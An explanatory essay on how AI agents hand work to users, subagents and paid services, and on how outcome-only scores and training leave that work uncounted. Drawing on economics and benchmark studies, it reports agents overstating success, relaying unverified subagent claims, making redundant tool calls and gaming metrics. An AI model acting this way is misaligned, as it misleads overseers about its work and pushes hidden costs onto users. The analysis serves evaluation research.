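# AI agents that hand work to users, subagents and outside services, and how evaluations can count it

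## What does it mean for an agent to offload work that nobody counts?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It reads a request, acts through a tool (opening a file, running a program, sending a message), reads the result and chooses its next action, until it stops. Developers use agents to write software, answer customers and do research, and they usually compare agents by how often each one completes its tasks. Agents often get help by asking people questions, starting other agents and calling paid services. Much of this is sensible, but a score that records only the finished task gives the agent credit for all of the work, including whatever others did.

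For example, an employee in a company's billing department might ask an agent to fix a bug in the billing software, and give it the bug report and access to the code. The software bills customers who switch plans mid-month for both plans in full, when they should pay for each plan only for the days they had it.

### How an evaluation scores the fix

An episode is one complete attempt at the task, from the request to the final result. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a trial, and separates the transcript (everything that happened) from the outcome (the state of the world at the end). If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, that message is part of the transcript, while the outcome is whether the database holds a reservation. For the billing bug, the outcome is the repaired code, and the natural way to check it is with automatic tests. One test might use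 a made-up customer who changes plan on the 11th and compare the invoice with the correct amount.

An outcome reward is a score that depends only on whether the final result passes such a check. For example, an agent gets 1 if its code passes and 0 if it fails. The same score can rank agents in an evaluation or guide a model's training.

Evaluators often record much more than this. Anthropic's sample evaluation for a login bug lists turns, tool calls, response times and tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write, and the unit providers usually bill by). But it lists these under "tracked metrics", separately from the graders that decide whether the agent passed, so effort can be recorded without affecting the score.

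### Three places the work can go

A handoff is any step of a task that an agent passes to a person, another agent or an outside service. The billing agent might ask its user, the employee, whether the company charges by the day or by the half-month. That takes a moment to answer, and the agent may have no other way to find out. It might also ask the employee to reproduce the fault on the live system, copy out forty invoices and mark the wrong ones, which could take an afternoon. If the tests pass, the agent gets the same score for either request.

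*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) is an evaluation built around handoffs of this kind. An agent provides technical support for a phone company, and only the customer can take some of the necessary steps, such as switching off airplane mode. The customer is a user simulator, a language model that plays the user during training or testing. It has 30 tools and the agent has 13. Success depends only on conditions in the final state, such as whether the phone has service, so the score doesn't reflect who did what.

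In that experiment, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points higher when it controlled every tool itself than when it had to hand over steps, and o4-mini's was 25 points higher. Both models are old now, but the comparison illustrates that directing a helper is also work.

An agent's score can also reflect some of the ability or patience of the helper it is talking to. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customer on 165 tasks from an earlier version of the benchmark. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tended to volunteer information early and keep cooperating when the agent made mistakes. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), changing only the simulator moved the agent's success rate by nearly 9 points.

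The second way to offload work is to give it to other agents. An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts is an orchestrator, and the agents it creates or calls to do those parts are subagents. The billing agent could work on the tests itself while a subagent finds every place in the code that calculates an invoice. In Anthropic's research system, a lead agent delegates to specialised subagents that work in parallel.

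Subagents are useful partly because they keep their intermediate work out of the main agent's context (the text available to the model). In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent searches through logs and files in its own context and returns only a summary. Intermediate steps also stay inside the subagent in Anthropic's agent-building toolkit, according to its documentation. Someone who read only the main agent's transcript would see one request and one reply, even if the subagent had opened dozens of files.

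Finally, the agent can hand work to an outside service. It might send the faulty invoice function to a stronger model and paste in the answer, or have a commercial tax service do the arithmetic. The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, a news report from July 2026, describes a pattern in which a cheaper model, Sonnet 5, does the work and consults the more expensive Fable 5 about once per task. Anthropic reported that the pair achieved about 92% of Fable 5's solo performance on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repair, for 63% of the cost.

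These routes can form chains. A subagent may call an outside model, which may call something else. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that long chains can leave an accountability vacuum, and argues that it may be neither feasible nor reasonable to expect the user at the top to audit a helper several links down.

### Effort and errors are separate omissions

Helpers take time, use tokens or charge fees, and they also make mistakes. An evaluation can miss either the resources they use or the mistakes they make, and counting the resources doesn't count the mistakes.

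Suppose the subagent in the billing task reports that two places in the code calculate invoices, but misses a third that handles customers who pay annually. The company correctly charges the subagent's tokens, 30 cents in all, to the task. The agent fixes only the two reported places, so annual customers are still billed twice. The tests pass because they cover only monthly customers, so the evaluation misses the subagent's error even though it counts the tokens.

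Now suppose the tests do cover annual customers. The subagent's mistake makes a test fail, which lowers the score, but the failure is recorded as the agent's. The subagent's effort still goes uncounted unless someone adds its 30 cents to the agent's bill.

Barres and colleagues measured both the cost and the errors of their simulated customers. Based on provider charges, with GPT-4.1 in both roles, the agent cost $0.086 per task on average and the simulated user $0.059, about two-fifths of the total. The charges could not reveal errors, so annotators read conversations to find them. They found simulator errors in 16% of telecom conversations, 40% of retail conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Most were harmless, but in 6%, 12% and 13% of conversations respectively, the simulator made the task impossible to complete. Errors this severe count against the agent, so failing to track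 helpers' errors can lower a score as well as raise it.

Commercial products can have the same gap. Anthropic says that a subagent's requests in Claude Code count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation, but counting requests doesn't detect false claims. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that its model Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

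Users' effort is hard to measure because nobody bills for it by the token. In *From Task Success to Productive Success*, Imai, İnan and Alikhani (2026) roughly estimate it as the tokens the user writes plus half the tokens the agent writes, assuming that reading takes less effort than composing. Among travel-planning sessions in the top quality group, this estimate ranged from 854 to 60,324, about a 70-fold difference. They warn that an agent can look helpful while shifting much of the work of reaching an understanding onto the user. Their method builds on PARADISE, a 1997 framework that combined task success and dialogue cost in one score for spoken dialogue systems.

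Imai and colleagues' measure works best when the user's work consists of conversation. An employee who spends an afternoon checking invoices and then types "done" adds almost nothing to the count. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that no count of tokens fully captures attention or mental load.

### When a handoff becomes offloading

An agent offloads work when it meets a target by handing part of the work to uncounted parties. An uncounted party is a person, agent or service whose effort or errors are not counted in the score.

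This definition doesn't depend on the agent's motive or on whether it disclosed the handoff. The agent may have asked the employee to check forty invoices because that was the safest way to repair a system that handles money, and it may have described the arrangement fully in its final message. It has still offloaded that work if the score leaves out the employee's afternoon. Whether outcome rewards make such handoffs more likely is a separate question about incentives.

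Whether a handoff is offloading depends on what the score counts, so the same action can be offloading under one evaluation and a counted handoff under another. If Sonnet 5 consults Fable 5 and the evaluator adds up the cost of both models, the stronger model's work is counted. If the evaluator reports only Sonnet 5's tokens, the same run is offloading. A handoff can also be partly counted, as when the bill included the subagent's 30 cents but nothing recorded its mistake.

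An honest report of failure is different because the agent gets no credit for the work it leaves to a person. If the billing agent writes that it could not find the cause and stops, the employee has to repair the software, but the agent has missed its target and scores 0.

Offloading also differs from a false claim of completion. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies "false success", in which an agent announces that it has finished but the actual state of the system contradicts it. On AppWorld, a suite of tasks in simulated personal apps, false success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly signal completion. Inspecting the system's state exposes false success but not offloading, because in offloading the state is right. A bug, for example, has been fixed, and the agent truthfully reports this, but the help it used has not been counted.

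An agent can pass a narrow check and still leave work for somebody else. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the claims it classified, or 69.3%, overstated the success of the task. In one case an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported "Done", but it had uploaded them to a different copy of the code from the one linked to the pull request, the formal proposal to merge the work into the project. An evaluator who looked only at those tests would have recorded a success, even though somebody would still have had to upload the changes to the right place.

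### One ledger for cost, another for contribution

A full account of an episode has to include what each participant spent and what each one added. In their survey of research on agent efficiency, *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, Liu and Li (2026) propose keeping "dual ledgers over the same execution". Both ledgers have a row for every event in the episode, such as a stretch of reasoning, a tool call or a message to another agent.

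The first ledger holds costs, in three columns that need not move together. One is for resources such as tokens and time, one for money, and one for risk, since a command that deletes a customer database may use very few tokens. The second ledger holds contributions. Write τ for the whole sequence of events and U(τ) for the usefulness of the result. The contribution of an event e is then

ΔU(e) = U(τ) − U(τ[e → ∅]),

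where τ[e → ∅] is the same episode with e removed or replaced by something neutral. To measure it, an evaluator restores the state just before the event, makes the change and runs the rest again.

In the billing task, suppose a successful repair has U = 1 and a failed one has U = 0. The subagent's search cost 30 cents, and without it the agent edits the wrong file and fails, so the search contributed 1. A long passage of the agent's own reasoning cost 90 cents, but the repair succeeds just as well without it, so it contributed 0. An outcome reward would be a single 1 for the whole episode, with no record of what each step cost or contributed.

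Liu and Li then use the ledgers to look for waste. They call an episode misaligned if some feasible alternative would achieve at least as much at lower cost, or more at no greater cost. The test is reasonable, but its results depend on which costs the ledgers include. Suppose the agent can repair the bug alone for $2, or for 50 cents plus an hour of the employee's time. The second option is more expensive once the employee's hourly wage is counted, but if the ledger omits that wage, the test marks the first option as wasteful and the second as an improvement.

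Liu and Li's survey concludes that existing evaluation protocols do not track whether savings on the agent's side shift work to human reviewers, the people who check and correct what agents produce. It adds that no study has jointly observed agent cost, reliability and human effort under matched conditions. These judgements about the literature establish that a measurement is missing, but not how much work is shifted. Even the survey's own template for recording an event, which has fields for tokens, delay, dollars and risk and identifies the actor as an agent or sub-agent, has no field for a person's time.

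An evaluation can record part of the human's work, at least indirectly. In *From Tasks to Turns*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) save the state of an episode before a human instruction and again after the work that follows it. They let an agent finish alone from each point, then compare the quality of the results and the tokens still needed. Of 506 valid comparisons drawn from real users' sessions, 409 ended in identical quality, but the tokens still needed rose in some and fell in others. A pass-or-fail score would have shown no difference in any of those 409. The method does not isolate the instruction's effect, because the agent was also working between the two points. It also does not convert human time into tokens, so evaluators must decide for themselves how many tokens an employee's hour is worth.

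## Why would rewarding results lead an agent to offload work?

Suppose an evaluator puts no value on the employee's hour. The agent's reason to use it up then comes from how the handoff affects the rest of the score, since putting no value on the hour doesn't by itself reward using it. A small model is enough to work out this effect.

### The highest-scoring policy ignores what the user spends

A task needs n units of work. The user does u of them and the agent does the rest. Success is worth V, each unit of the agent's work costs c, and each unit of the user's work costs k. If the score includes the agent's cost but not the user's, then

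score = V − c(n − u)

true value = V − c(n − u) − ku.

Each unit of work that moves from the agent to the user raises the score by c, however large k is, but changes the true value by c − k. So whenever the score penalizes the agent's own work, an agent following the highest-scoring policy (its way of choosing actions) hands over every unit it can, even when k is greater than c and the handover lowers the true value.

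For example, suppose a task takes 10 units of work and success is worth 1. Each unit subtracts 0.05 from the true value if the agent does it and 0.10 if the user does, but the score counts only the agent's work. If the agent does all 10 units, the score and the true value are both 0.5. If it does 2 units and passes 8 to the user, the score rises to 0.9, but the true value falls to 0.1 because the user's work subtracts another 0.80.

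By the same calculation, many handoffs are worthwhile. If the employee already knows the answers that the agent would have to search for, each unit of the employee's work might take only 0.02 off the true value. Handing over 8 units then raises the true value overall, from 0.5 to 0.74.

A handoff can also change the chance of success, and it takes some work to arrange. Let that chance go from p₀ to p₁, and let each unit passed over cost the agent h in explanations. Handing over u units raises the average score when

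(p₁ − p₀)V + u(c − h) > 0.

In the example, with h at zero, the second term is 0.4. The handoff therefore scores higher than working alone even if the user's mistakes cut the success rate from 100% to just above 60%. At 70%, the average score is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for working alone, but the true value is −0.2, so it would have been better not to attempt the task.

An outcome reward in the strict sense counts no costs at all, not even the agent's. Then c and h drop out of the score, and a handoff pays only if it makes success more likely. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, derive this condition for a language model choosing between its own knowledge and an external tool. The tool is worth calling when

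P(correct with tool) − P(correct without) > (λ/R)(cost with tool − cost without),

where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight on cost. If λ is zero, an improvement of one in ten thousand justifies the call. In the example above, if the user's 8 units of checking lifted the success rate from 95% to 96%, the outcome reward would rise by 0.01 and the true value would fall by 0.39.

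An agent thus has two separate incentives to offload work. It can save its own counted effort, and it can use someone else's effort to gain a little reliability. A limit on tokens or turns can create the first incentive even when the score doesn't penalize effort, because an agent that runs out of turns fails.

### Training needs no intention to shirk

Reinforcement learning makes whatever preceded a high score more likely to happen again. A common version for language models, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the attempts. The advantage of attempt i, which sets how strongly training reinforces or suppresses it, is

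Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a model attempts the 10-unit task four times. Three times it does all the work and scores 0.5, and once it happens to pass 8 units to the user and scores 0.9. The mean is 0.6, so the handoff gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58, and training makes the handoff more common. This doesn't require the model to know that using the user's time carries no penalty, or to represent the user's time at all.

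This procedure also doesn't separate the useful parts of an attempt from the wasteful ones. GRPO with an outcome-only reward gives every turn in an attempt the same advantage (*Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, 2026). In the billing task, the message asking the employee to check forty invoices would get as much reinforcement as the edit that repaired the code.

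A real employee might give up at the tenth invoice and the task would then fail, so the score would reflect some of the employee's effort. A user simulator checks the fortieth invoice as readily as the first unless someone programs it to do otherwise, which removes even this indirect penalty for offloading work. The same work trains its agent with simulated users of this kind on Tau-Bench, the forerunner of τ²-Bench, where the reported result is the pass rate.

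Developers can get the same effect without training anything. Suppose a company tries two prompts on the same model. One tells it to work out what it can from the files, and the other tells it to confirm each assumption with the user. If the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 0.9, the company picks the second. A customer who compares two finished models by their benchmark scores selects in the same way. Selection is limited to the available candidates, but it can give users more work without any intent on the part of the developer or the model.

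### When several people produce one result

Economists studied this problem in human organisations long before language models existed. They call it moral hazard when people whose effort others cannot observe have a reason to put in too little. Bengt Holmström asked in a 1982 paper whether any way of sharing a team's earnings could solve it. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, states Holmström's result and fills gaps in the original proof.

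Each of n team members chooses how hard to work, and their efforts jointly produce an output worth x. Each member cares about pay minus the personal cost of effort. Nobody can observe anyone else's effort, so pay can depend only on x. If the members' shares always add up to exactly x, no sharing rule makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium, because at least one member would gain by changing only their own effort.

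Rewarding results can lead an agent to offload work for the same reason that two partners who split their earnings equally may work too little. If an extra hour of work brings in $30 and takes effort that the partner working it values at $20, the hour is worth working. But that partner receives only $15, so working it leaves them $5 worse off. Each partner would have to receive the full $30 to choose correctly, and the partnership has only $30 to divide between them.

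Unequal or irregular shares don't help. If output falls slightly short, any member could have caused it, so every member's pay has to drop by enough to deter that member from slacking. In a team of n, those cuts add up to at least n times the smallest saving any one member could make by slacking. For small shortfalls, that total is more than the lost output.

Holmström proposed dropping the requirement that the team keep everything it produces. If each member receives a bonus when output reaches the efficient target and nothing when it doesn't, everyone has a reason to work, provided that each bonus exceeds the member's cost of effort. Rasmusen (1987) notes in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* that this works for members who are indifferent to risk but not generally for those who dislike it.

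AI developers already have this freedom, since training rewards don't come out of a limited budget. They can give every agent in a team a full 1 for a success. The target bonus deters a team member from slacking because the others' efforts stay fixed, so output falls below the target and the bonus is lost. But it doesn't prevent offloading, because an agent that asks its user to do more can cut its own work and still reach the target. The theorem's starting point, that a joint result doesn't reveal who produced it, still applies.

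Research on teams of language models starts from the same problem. In *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame*, Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025) argue on conceptual grounds, without experiments, that a training method that labels every step of a successful run as valid does not penalise inefficiency or free-riding. Zhang (2026) notes informally in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* that a shared reward cannot isolate the value of an orchestrator's decision to create a subagent. This allows for lazy agents and for subagents that run in parallel needlessly.

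### When one task is easier to measure than another

Offloading is perhaps closer to a different problem, in which one worker has several duties and the employer can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Teachers can respond by working harder, or by spending less time on curiosity and creative thinking and more on the basic skills in the test. They can also cheat, and in 1989 a South Carolina school caught a teacher giving pupils the answers.

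In their model, a worker divides attention between two activities, and the personal cost, C(t₁ + t₂), depends only on the total. If one activity pays more per hour at the margin, the worker moves hours to it, so an employer who wants both must reward them equally. If the employer can't measure one activity, its reward is zero, and the other's must be zero too.

Their theorem about a home contractor makes this precise. Speed is measurable, while care and helpful advice are not, and a job done without any care is worth nothing to the homeowner. Among contracts that pay a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to measured performance, the best one sets the bonus to zero, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. This assumes that people will work up to some number of hours without a bonus. On a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide those hours as the homeowner asks, but would spend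 them all on speed if there were any bonus for it.

In the billing task, passing the tests is the measured duty and sparing the employee's time is the unmeasured one.

*Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's 2016 Nobel lecture, describes a variation that comes even closer. Measured output is x = e₁ + e₂, but the employer values only e₁, so the worker can raise the measure through e₂ without producing anything the employer values. The bank Wells Fargo rewarded branch managers for selling more products, and some opened accounts that customers had not asked for. The accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and the bank paid $185 million in penalties. Unlike those accounts, an offloaded repair is real, but the score overstates its value by the cost of the employee's work.

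*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) applied the multitask result to AI. A designer may think of "get coffee" as one task when it is two, getting coffee and not harming anyone on the way. Rewarding one can worsen performance on the other.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) presents the idea as a theorem about AI agents. In its model, an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The agent's behaviour reflects a mixture of the evaluation's weights and the designer's true priorities, where λ is the evaluation's share (a different λ from the one in the tool condition). The unevaluated dimensions then get no more effort than they should, and generally less.

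The effect can be large. Suppose passing the tests and sparing the user work matter equally, but only passing the tests is rewarded, and λ is 0.8. If quality grows with the square root of effort, the agent should split its effort evenly, but it puts about 96% into the tests.

Wang and Huang assume that the agent behaves as if it made these calculations, whether or not it really does. Their proof doesn't depend on a particular training method, but it assumes that behaviour follows the weights in this way. It also includes no other party who could take on the work. The proof predicts that the agent will neglect what the evaluation leaves out, which is a weaker claim than that it will pass work to a user.

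They also argue that evaluation falls further behind as agents get more tools, because every pair of tools that interact adds something new to check. Ten tools make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. This seems more plausible for errors than for costs, because the fees of all twenty tools can be added up without checking the pairs.

### Language models are not employees

Some of the economists' assumptions fit trained agents well. Evaluators measure some things and miss others, agents have limited tokens and turns, and training moves behaviour towards what scores well. But a worker finds effort burdensome whether or not the employer measures it, while a language model's effort affects its reward only if a designer penalizes or limits it. So the c in the model is partly a design choice. A developer who penalizes an agent for using its own tokens, to make it efficient, also gives it a reason to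 use other people's time.

Holmstrom and Milgrom say that their analysis doesn't need workers who dislike risk, so it can apply to reinforcement learning, which usually aims at the highest average reward. The standard theory also requires the job to be at least as attractive as the worker's alternatives, but a model in training can't resign. Its user can stop answering, although a simulated user generally doesn't.

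The fixed wage has no good equivalent in training. A contractor on a fixed wage still does some work, but if every attempt in a GRPO group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. However, developers can observe far more than employers can. They can log every token, tool call and message, so they could measure much of what an agent's score leaves out, although the user's attention is hard to measure.

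Training can only strengthen behaviour that turns up in an attempt, whereas people can read a contract and work out in advance how to benefit from it. We can predict that training will tend towards the highest-scoring policy, but experiments have to show whether it gets there.

### What models have learned to do with free help

The best evidence so far concerns tools. Zeng and colleagues trained models to solve competition mathematics with a Python interpreter, rewarding only correct answers. During training, a model with 7 billion parameters went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per problem. Many of those calls were probably useful, since the trained model's accuracy on one set of problems was 40%, compared with 10% for the model it started from. But the number of rounds also rose above the researchers' estimate of the most a correct answer should need.

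*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) reports similar growth in redundant tool calls in a smaller model trained with GRPO on questions that take several steps to answer. It calls this "cognitive offloading", a term that covers needless tool use whether or not the score counts the tool's cost.

Models may also offload work because they misjudge what they know. Zeng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls even on problems it solved more than 90% of the time without tools. They reduced another model's calls by 82.8% by training it to prefer correct answers with few calls over correct answers with many. They describe this as correcting the model's self-knowledge, but the training also penalises calls, so the reduction doesn't show whether the extra calls came from the original reward or from misjudgement.

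In *Translate-R1*, Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on problems in 22 languages and let it call a translator, a language model about thirty times larger, up to twice per problem. They compared training with no translator, with a translator the model could use without penalty, and with a translator whose use was penalized.

When the translator was free, the model used it heavily whether or not it improved the score. On mathematics in languages with little training data, the model's score rose from 30.1% to 62.8%. On mathematics in widely used languages such as French and Chinese, its use of the translator rose from 0.7% to 87.7%, but its score stayed at 64.3%.

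The incentive model does not predict that last result. A call that neither improves the answer nor saves counted effort leaves the score unchanged, so the reward should neither encourage nor discourage it. Jayarao and colleagues found that calls rose early in training in the languages that needed them, then spread to nearly everything. The habit seems to have carried over from cases where it raised the score to cases where it made no difference, because the reward did not penalize it. If this happens generally, offloading could be more common than the incentive model predicts.

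These experiments support the claim that training increases the use of help that it doesn't penalize. None of them tested this with a human helper, so it is a prediction that agents would also take up more of an employee's time if training didn't penalize it.

### When offloading fails to pay or never gets learned

Removing the helper stops an agent from offloading work to it, but can also lower the agent's performance. Jayarao and colleagues' model, trained without the translator, reached only 28% on mathematics in the less common languages.

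Handing work to a helper who is worse at the task can also lower the agent's reward, but only if the loss in results exceeds what the agent saves by not doing the work. If the reward depended only on the outcome, a loss like the 18-point drop in GPT-4.1's phone-support results would discourage handoffs. If the evaluator also penalized the agent's own work, as in the 10-unit example, the saving of 0.4 would outweigh the loss of 0.18. In the translation experiment, the model almost never called the translator on instruction-following tasks, where translating brought no benefit, even when calls were free.

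Charging for the help changes the sums directly. If the evaluator charges q for each unit of the user's work, the condition for a handoff to pay becomes

(p₁ − p₀)V + u(c − h − q) > 0.

When q equals the true cost k, a handoff raises the score only if it raises the true value. In the example, with q set to the true cost of 0.10, handing off 8 units lowers the score by 0.4. A penalty on questions to the user would work the same way.

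Discouraging calls during training changes what models learn. Zeng and colleagues continued training their 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty of 0.05 per call, and calls in later tests fell from 5.1 to 1.7 per problem. Its average accuracy fell by 1.1 points, while a larger model's rose by 0.9. In *AdaTIR* (2026), a model trained to avoid unnecessary calls made 0.02 calls per problem on easy school mathematics, while the comparison model made 0.83.

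But a penalty for using help can also discourage help that would raise the total reward. When Jayarao and colleagues deducted 0.1 from the reward for every translation, the model nearly stopped translating multiple-choice questions in the less common languages, and its score on them fell from 76.0% to 48.7%. Translating would still have earned more reward overall, because two calls would have lost 0.2 and gained about 0.27 through better accuracy, but the model didn't learn to do so. The researchers' explanation is that the model sometimes got the right answer without understanding the question, and training favoured these lucky answers because they earned more than correct answers that used a translation. When the researchers applied the penalty only if several attempts without the translator had succeeded, the score rose back to 74.5%.

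Finally, training can't reinforce a handoff that never occurs. Zeng and colleagues cite evidence that reinforcement learning rarely takes a model beyond what it could already produce with enough attempts. But even a rare handoff can occur often enough to be reinforced. If a model asks its user to take over the work once in a thousand attempts, a group of 32 attempts has about a 3% chance of including such a request. Over 10,000 groups, about 315 would include one. Requests would be much more common if the developer started with a prompt telling the model to ask whenever it is unsure.

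## When should an agent ask the user for help, and do agents get this right?

Suppose the billing agent can't tell from the files whether the company charges by the day or by the half-month. It can ask the employee, which will take some of their time, or guess, which may take much more of it later. Decision theorists compare such options using the value of information, which is how much better a decision turns out on average when the decision-maker learns something first.

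### The cost of a question and the cost of a wrong guess

Let p be the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L the user's loss if it is, and k the cost to the user of answering a question. If the answer settles the matter, the agent should ask when

pL > k.

Suppose a wrong guess takes the employee 60 minutes to repair and a question takes 3 minutes to answer. If the guess has a 30% chance of being wrong, guessing leads to 18 minutes of repair on average, so asking saves 15 minutes. If the chance is 3%, guessing leads to only 1.8 minutes of repair on average, so asking wastes 1.2 minutes. The two options take equal time on average when the chance is 3/60, or 5%.

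If an answer lowers the chance of error from p to p′ without eliminating it, asking is worthwhile when (p − p′)L > k. A vague question that lowers the chance from 30% to 28% saves 1.2 minutes of expected repair but takes 3 minutes, so an agent that is right to ask can still waste the user's time by asking badly.

A score can distort this decision by leaving out the time spent on either questions or repairs. If an evaluator deducts q points for a question and r for a wrong guess, the agent scores highest by asking when p is greater than q/r. With no penalty for questions, q is zero and the agent asks whenever it has any doubt. Asking at a 3% chance of error loses the employee 1.2 minutes on average compared with guessing. If questions are penalized but wrong guesses are not, r is zero and the agent never asks. At a 30% chance of error, guessing takes the employee an extra 15 minutes on average.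 A score can miss repairs if, for example, the employee makes them after the evaluator has recorded a success.

The agent's choice depends only on the ratio between the penalties for questions and repairs. If an evaluator sets both at half the time they really take, 1.5 minutes for a question and 30 for a repair, the agent still asks when its chance of error is above 5%. But if the penalty is the full 3 minutes for a question and only 10 for a repair, the agent guesses until its chance of error reaches 30%. An accurate penalty for questions can therefore leave users worse off if the penalty for repairs is too low.

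### When the user can correct the agent afterwards

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, give a more general form of the rule. The agent doesn't know what the user wants, but it has a set of possible intentions, each with a weight for how likely it is. Let V(act) be the expected value of acting on that belief now. The value of asking is

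V(ask) = E[value of acting after the answer] − cost of the question − cost of the answer,

where E is the average over the answers the user might give. The agent asks only if V(ask) is greater than V(act). In the billing example at a 30% chance of error, acting is worth −18 minutes and asking −3, leaving out the value of the repaired software, which is the same either way.

Their method, REVOIR, has a language model estimate these quantities. The model lists several things the user might mean, drafts some questions, simulates the answer each kind of user would give, and scores the best action it could take after each answer.

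The general form also covers users who speak up after the agent has acted. If the employee can spot a wrong invoice at once and report it in 2 minutes, a wrong guess takes 2 minutes of their time instead of 60. At a 30% chance of error, guessing then loses 0.6 minutes on average, so the 3-minute question isn't worth asking. In tests with a small model on ambiguous factual questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when the simulated user could correct its answers, and the total of questions and corrections fell. With every other method tested, the total rose.

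On simulated cooking tasks, where users had unstated preferences such as non-dairy milk, REVOIR met about half of these preferences without seeing any example users beforehand. An agent that always asked did about as well but asked 11 times as many questions, most of which seem to have added very little.

Reasoning for longer didn't make models ask more questions. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few when Nguyen-Hien and colleagues raised its reasoning effort above "low", and other reasoning models showed a similar trend. The researchers suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to improve their answers rather than to consider whether they need more information.

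### HiL-Bench

HiL-Bench tests whether agents notice that they need to ask for help (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026, *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*). The researchers started with software and database tasks that the best models could usually do. People then created three to five gaps, called blockers, in each task. The benchmark has 300 tasks, 150 of each kind, with 1,131 blockers in total.

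In 42% of the blockers, a necessary value is missing. For example, one database task requires the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". Another 36% are ambiguous, and the remaining 22% are contradictory, such as a request for statistics on northern California schools that names southern ones. An agent usually has to start work before it can spot a blocker. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the database blockers when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

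The agent can ask for help through a tool called ask_human. A language model behind the tool compares each question with a list of the task's blockers. If the question targets a blocker, the tool returns the missing information, and otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". The researchers kept a task only if models without the tool passed it at most 5% of the time, and they checked that models could generally pass when given all the missing information.

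Two quantities describe how well an agent asks:

precision = relevant questions / all questions

recall = blockers resolved / all blockers

The benchmark's main measure, Ask-F1, combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions, of which four are relevant. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

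The table shows Trinh and colleagues' results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Task | Model | Passed with full information | Passed with ask_human | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database | GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
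| Database | Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Software | GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software | GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

Every model did far worse when it had to work out what to ask, even though the answers were always available.

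### Too few questions, and some bad ones

These results mostly suggest that agents ask too little. Each blocker needs its own question, and an agent must resolve all of them to pass. GPT-5.3-Codex asked an average of 1.0 question per database task, though the tasks had about four blockers each. Guessing almost always failed on these tasks, so by the value-of-information rule GPT-5.3-Codex should have asked many more questions.

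Claude Opus 4.6 had a different problem on software tasks. It asked 4.7 questions per task, more than the average of 3.6 blockers, but nearly three-quarters of its questions were irrelevant and it resolved only about a third of the blockers. It also didn't always ask when it noticed a problem. The researchers examined 20 database failures in which Claude had pursued the wrong goal or made something up. In 8 of them, it submitted its output despite explicit evidence that the output was wrong, although it could have used ask_human.

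Trinh and colleagues partly blame earlier benchmarks, which give agents complete instructions and reward only a correct result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing requirement scores the same on these benchmarks as one that asks.

The benchmark can't be used to estimate how often agents ask too few questions in ordinary use, because every task has blockers. The researchers also rejected any blocker that an experienced developer could guess. In most real requests, a wrong guess is probably much less likely, so the right number of questions is lower too.

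Ask-F1 also doesn't measure the user's effort, so a relevant question counts the same whether it takes ten seconds or an hour to answer. Under Trinh and colleagues' definition, an agent can even raise its score by repeating a question. Suppose an agent asks one relevant question and three irrelevant ones, and resolves one of four blockers. Its precision, recall and Ask-F1 are all 25%. If it makes the user answer the same relevant question nine more times, its recall stays at 25%, but its precision rises to 77% and its Ask-F1 to 38%.

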